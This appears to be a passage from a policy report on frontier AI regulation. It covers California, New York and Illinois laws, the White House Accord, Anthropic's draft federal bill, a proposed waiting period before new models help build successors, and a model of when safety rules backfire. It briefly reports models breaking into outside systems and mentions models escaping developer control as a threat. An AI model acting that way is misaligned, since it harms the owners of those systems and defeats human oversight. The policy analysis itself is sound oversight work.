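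Evaluators inside the company make the other requirements easier to enforce. In the earlier calculation of fines, when the chance of catching a cheat rose from 10 to 40 percent, the highest compliance cost at which any fine could still deter cheating rose from 5 to 8.75. A government that wants to require delays should therefore get evaluators in place first. Otherwise it will rely on developers to report how they use their own unreleased models.

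Securing model weights is expensive, but it partly benefits the developer, because a thief who copies its model can compete with it. A developer will therefore accept more expense for security than for a delay. But like a monitoring duty, a security rule that applied only to closed models would give developers a reason to publish their weights.

### What the state laws and the Accord require

California, New York and Illinois all began with the cheap requirements, which the American Enterprise Institute groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois then added an annual audit. Ziosi and colleagues call California's SB 53 a critical first step but say it should not be the last. They want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models take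 over building better AI models.

California is trying to tighten its standard. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, about fourteen months after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a cap on recursive self-improvement and emergency powers to shut down AI systems. This is some evidence that a state can start with a light standard and tighten it later, but the proposal is not yet law. It also followed a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems, and California might have moved more slowly without those incidents.

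The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Accord calls for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

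A promise that is only "morally binding" is easy to sign, because a company can drop it later and risk only its reputation. The six signatures are therefore weak evidence of how strict a binding version could be. The Free Press Journal notes that the Accord leaves room for later federal legislation, and the companies' response to a binding bill would be better evidence.

### Anthropic's draft bill

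Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these terms and the criticism that followed.

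Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's version was weaker because it made it much harder to block models and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI said that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft forbids paying an evaluator according to its findings, but evaluators would know that a developer could hire a different one the next year.

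In the same month, Anthropic proposed a better arrangement to California, in which developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying their auditors directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). This would cost developers about the same and remove much of an auditor's reason to please them, provided that the state also chose who audits whom. OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

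Involving a court has some merit. A developer that fears an arbitrary or political shutdown will accept only weaker rules elsewhere, just as one that fears mistaken fines will, and a judge who asks for evidence reduces that fear. The draft's high thresholds are harder to defend. If a model had already hacked a company, Commerce could block it only by showing that something far worse was imminent, and by then there might be no time to go to court. A lower threshold for a short suspension, with a hearing within days, would still protect developers from arbitrary shutdowns and reduce the danger of acting too late.

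Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws in its October draft was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for carelessness. He also wanted the government to be able to block any training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Anthropic thus moved to a much stricter position than the draft's within about six weeks. A legislator who had treated the draft as the most Anthropic would accept would have set the standard too low.

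### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's most unusual proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. This would give people time to test each model before it speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, and the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

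A wait is workable only while the developers that observe it stay ahead of those that don't. Suppose they lead the nearest unbound rival by 240 days and each wait delays them by 75 days. Three waits use up 225 days of that lead, and a fourth would put the rival ahead. But the rival may depend on their work, for example by training on their models' answers or copying their published methods. If half of the rival's progress depends on theirs, each 75-day delay also slows the rival by 37.5 days. The lead then shrinks by only 37.5 days per wait, so they can wait six times and stay ahead.

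In general, if L is the lead, w the cost of each wait and f the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader's, the number of waits that fit is

L / (w × (1 − f))

rounded down. The table replaces the assumed lead with current estimates for Chinese models, since a federal law would bind every American developer.

| Estimate of the lead | Days | Waits that fit if the rival is independent | Waits that fit if half its progress depends on the leader |
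|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson's average for open models, early 2026 | 120 | 1 | 3 |
| The lower end of Amodei's range | 180 | 2 | 4 |
| CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 240 | 3 | 6 |
| The upper end of Ahmed's estimate | 270 | 3 | 7 |
| The upper end of Amodei's range | 365 | 4 | 9 |

Nobody has measured the share that depends on the leader, and the dispute over distillation is largely about how large that share is. The wait could also change it. If a developer sells its new model during the wait, a foreign laboratory could buy access and use the model for its own research before the developer is allowed to. The proposed wording would also forbid this use, but the developer would have to detect it.

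The example probably exaggerates how much of the lead a wait would use up at present. During the 75 days, researchers keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, they do as much in 75 days with the old model as they would in 50 with the new one, so they lose 25 days. Nine such waits would fit into a lead of 240 days, even if the rival were independent. If the new model would make research four times as fast, they would lose about 56 days per wait, and only four waits would fit. Waits therefore use up more of the lead as AI does more of the research, which is also when they are most needed.

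### Is the wait long enough?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement, starting in January 2027. This wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All of these figures are highly uncertain.

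By these estimates, the whole series of waits could fit within a six-month lead, but only because the waits don't delay very much. Lifland supports them as a first step and would make them longer. He thinks making the risk very small will require many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. He also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, since it would restrain research continuously.

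Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If a few months of testing per model is enough, the proposal fits within most estimates of the lead. If the research takes years, the lead is too short, and a government would need an agreement with China or a way to slow China down.

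Häggström objects on moral grounds to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait alone. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. He would clearly be right if that company's model were the only dangerous one. But American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 75-day wait by one of them could put another in front. Whether that would be worse depends on whether the new leader is less careful and whether Anthropic's example would persuade anyone else to wait.

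Others question whether losing the lead would be so dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead would have to be, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether that country could slow down alone. It notes that the need for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. If either doubt is justified, the United States can accept more waits than the table suggests.

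Some people object to any slowdown because it would postpone useful technology. Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, replies that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would leave progress much faster than it is today (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead to Amodei's role, arguing that Anthropic is winning the race and that the industry shouldn't police itself. A wait set by law would partly answer Karpf's objection, as long as an independent agency decided its length and which models it covered.

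The definition of "significantly greater capabilities" may be the easiest part of the proposal to evade. Suppose a model must wait if it scores at least 10 points more than the developer's previous one. A developer could make five improvements of 4 points each and gain 20 points without waiting. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait. The third new model would then be 12 points ahead and would have to wait.

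### When a rule makes every company better off

A standard doesn't have to leave companies worse off. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* studies a general developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise that level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, the two companies share revenue equal to the final level of safety.

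When the two companies split revenue evenly and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 3/16, or about 0.188.

Now suppose the government requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone, slightly below the level the product reached with no rule. The developer knows the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it can stop spending on safety. The specialist then has to add the whole 0.49 itself, which costs 0.240 and brings in 0.245. It stays because it still makes a profit of 0.005. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was with no rule.

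The fall in safety can be larger. If the companies split revenue evenly, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone lowers safety to the floor, so safety can fall by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. In the paper's own example, the companies also renegotiate their shares. The developer ends up with about 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, so the specialist would do equally well by leaving. The paper proves that some weak floor on the specialist backfires in every game of this type, unless one company takes all the revenue.

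A stronger rule on both companies has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1. Each adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5, so each earns 0.25, a third more than with no rule. An agreement alone couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would gain by adding less than it promised.

| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
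|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist must reach 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The same, but the specialist escapes the rule | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |

Both companies would choose the rule in the third row over having no rule, so the participation constraint doesn't bind. They would also prefer some stricter versions to no rule. If the developer had to supply half of the required safety, the government could raise the final level to 1.5, three times what the companies would choose for themselves, before either company did worse than with no rule.

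In the last row, a specialist that could escape the rule while the developer still had to obey would earn 0.313 instead of 0.25. The developer would then earn less than with no rule and might want to leave too. A rule that benefits everyone may therefore still need enforcement, because each company does best when only the other has to obey.

Another assumption of the model is that customers pay for safety. A hospital may pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers pay extra for one that refuses to help strangers build weapons. If safety brought in no revenue, the developer would spend nothing on it without a rule. A weak rule therefore couldn't make it spend less, but a strong rule wouldn't increase its profits either. We should expect companies to welcome strict rules on reliability more readily than on catastrophic misuse.

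Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at frontier developers, who can't be expected to do it alone. The model supports regulating both. But it gives a reason not to start with a weak rule on hospitals, banks and other users, because their suppliers might respond by doing less to make their products safe. If a government regulates users first, it should require more safety than products already have.

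### Signs that the level is wrong

Officials will rarely get a standard right the first time, and most signs of a mistake have more than one explanation.

| Sign | What it suggests | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage passes the break-even point | Too strict | Customers are switching for price or quality |
| Several careful developers withdraw similar products | Too strict | They are putting pressure on the legislature |
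| Many developers stop just below a threshold | Too strict just above it | Cheaper training methods have made larger runs unnecessary |
| Every company passes and none has changed its practice | Too weak | Companies improved in advance because they expected the rule |
| Serious accidents trigger no duty | Too weak | The level is right but the definitions are too narrow |
| Legislators drop a requirement that companies couldn't have escaped by moving | Diluted by an empty threat | The requirement had other faults |
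| A company adopts a precaution that it said would drive it away | Diluted by an empty threat | An accident has changed what the company gains from it |

Full compliance with a rule, as with a treaty, can mean either that the rule requires little that is new or that it works so well that nobody wants to break it. Officials can tell the difference only if they recorded what companies were doing before the rule was proposed, so they should collect this information first, even if it delays the rule by a month or two.

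To detect empty threats, officials can keep a public record of each company's warning that it might leave. The record should include the requirement the company objected to, where it said it would go, what the legislature did, and what the company did next. For example, after California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, Illinois required audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. That doesn't prove either company would have stayed in California under the same requirement, but it is a good reason to ask for more evidence the next time someone says audits will drive developers out.

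### Rules for revising it

The legislature should set the dates of reviews, and the evidence to be considered, before it knows whom the results will favour. Anthropic has proposed that large developers publish risk reports at least every six months, which would suit a review twice a year. Developers should also get a schedule of likely increases in the standard, because a company deciding where to build a data centre can plan for a known increase but may avoid a place where the standard could rise by any amount.

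Tightening should be quicker than loosening when the danger is irreversible. Nobody can recall a dangerous model published while the standard was too weak, but companies that trained a model abroad while it was too strict can often come back. An agency could therefore be allowed to tighten a rule immediately after a serious accident, subject to a full review within 90 days, but to loosen it only at a scheduled review. There is less reason for this difference when harms are milder and additive, so the agency could treat overly weak and overly strict rules alike.

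The definition of who must comply also needs regular revision. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. A fixed computing threshold, however, becomes too narrow over time. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁶ in about eight months, and its developer could then avoid the Illinois Act altogether. An agency could keep the threshold as a first filter but also cover any model that matches the tested abilities of those already covered.

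A company that asks for a looser rule should have to name the requirement, show what it costs and let an outside evaluator check the figures. If the agency grants the request, the concession should expire after a year unless the company makes its case again, since a company's gain from staying changes over time.

An agency could revise the waiting period in the same way. Suppose the lead starts at 240 days and the agency expects each wait to shorten it by 25. After three waits, it should expect a lead of about 165 days. If the measured lead is longer than that, the agency can lengthen the next wait. If the lead is much shorter, perhaps 100 days, the agency should find out whether rivals are copying the new models before it shortens the wait, since better protection against copying might restore the lead instead. Estimates of the lead currently differ by several months, so the agency should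 use the same tests each time and average the results for several models before it changes anything.
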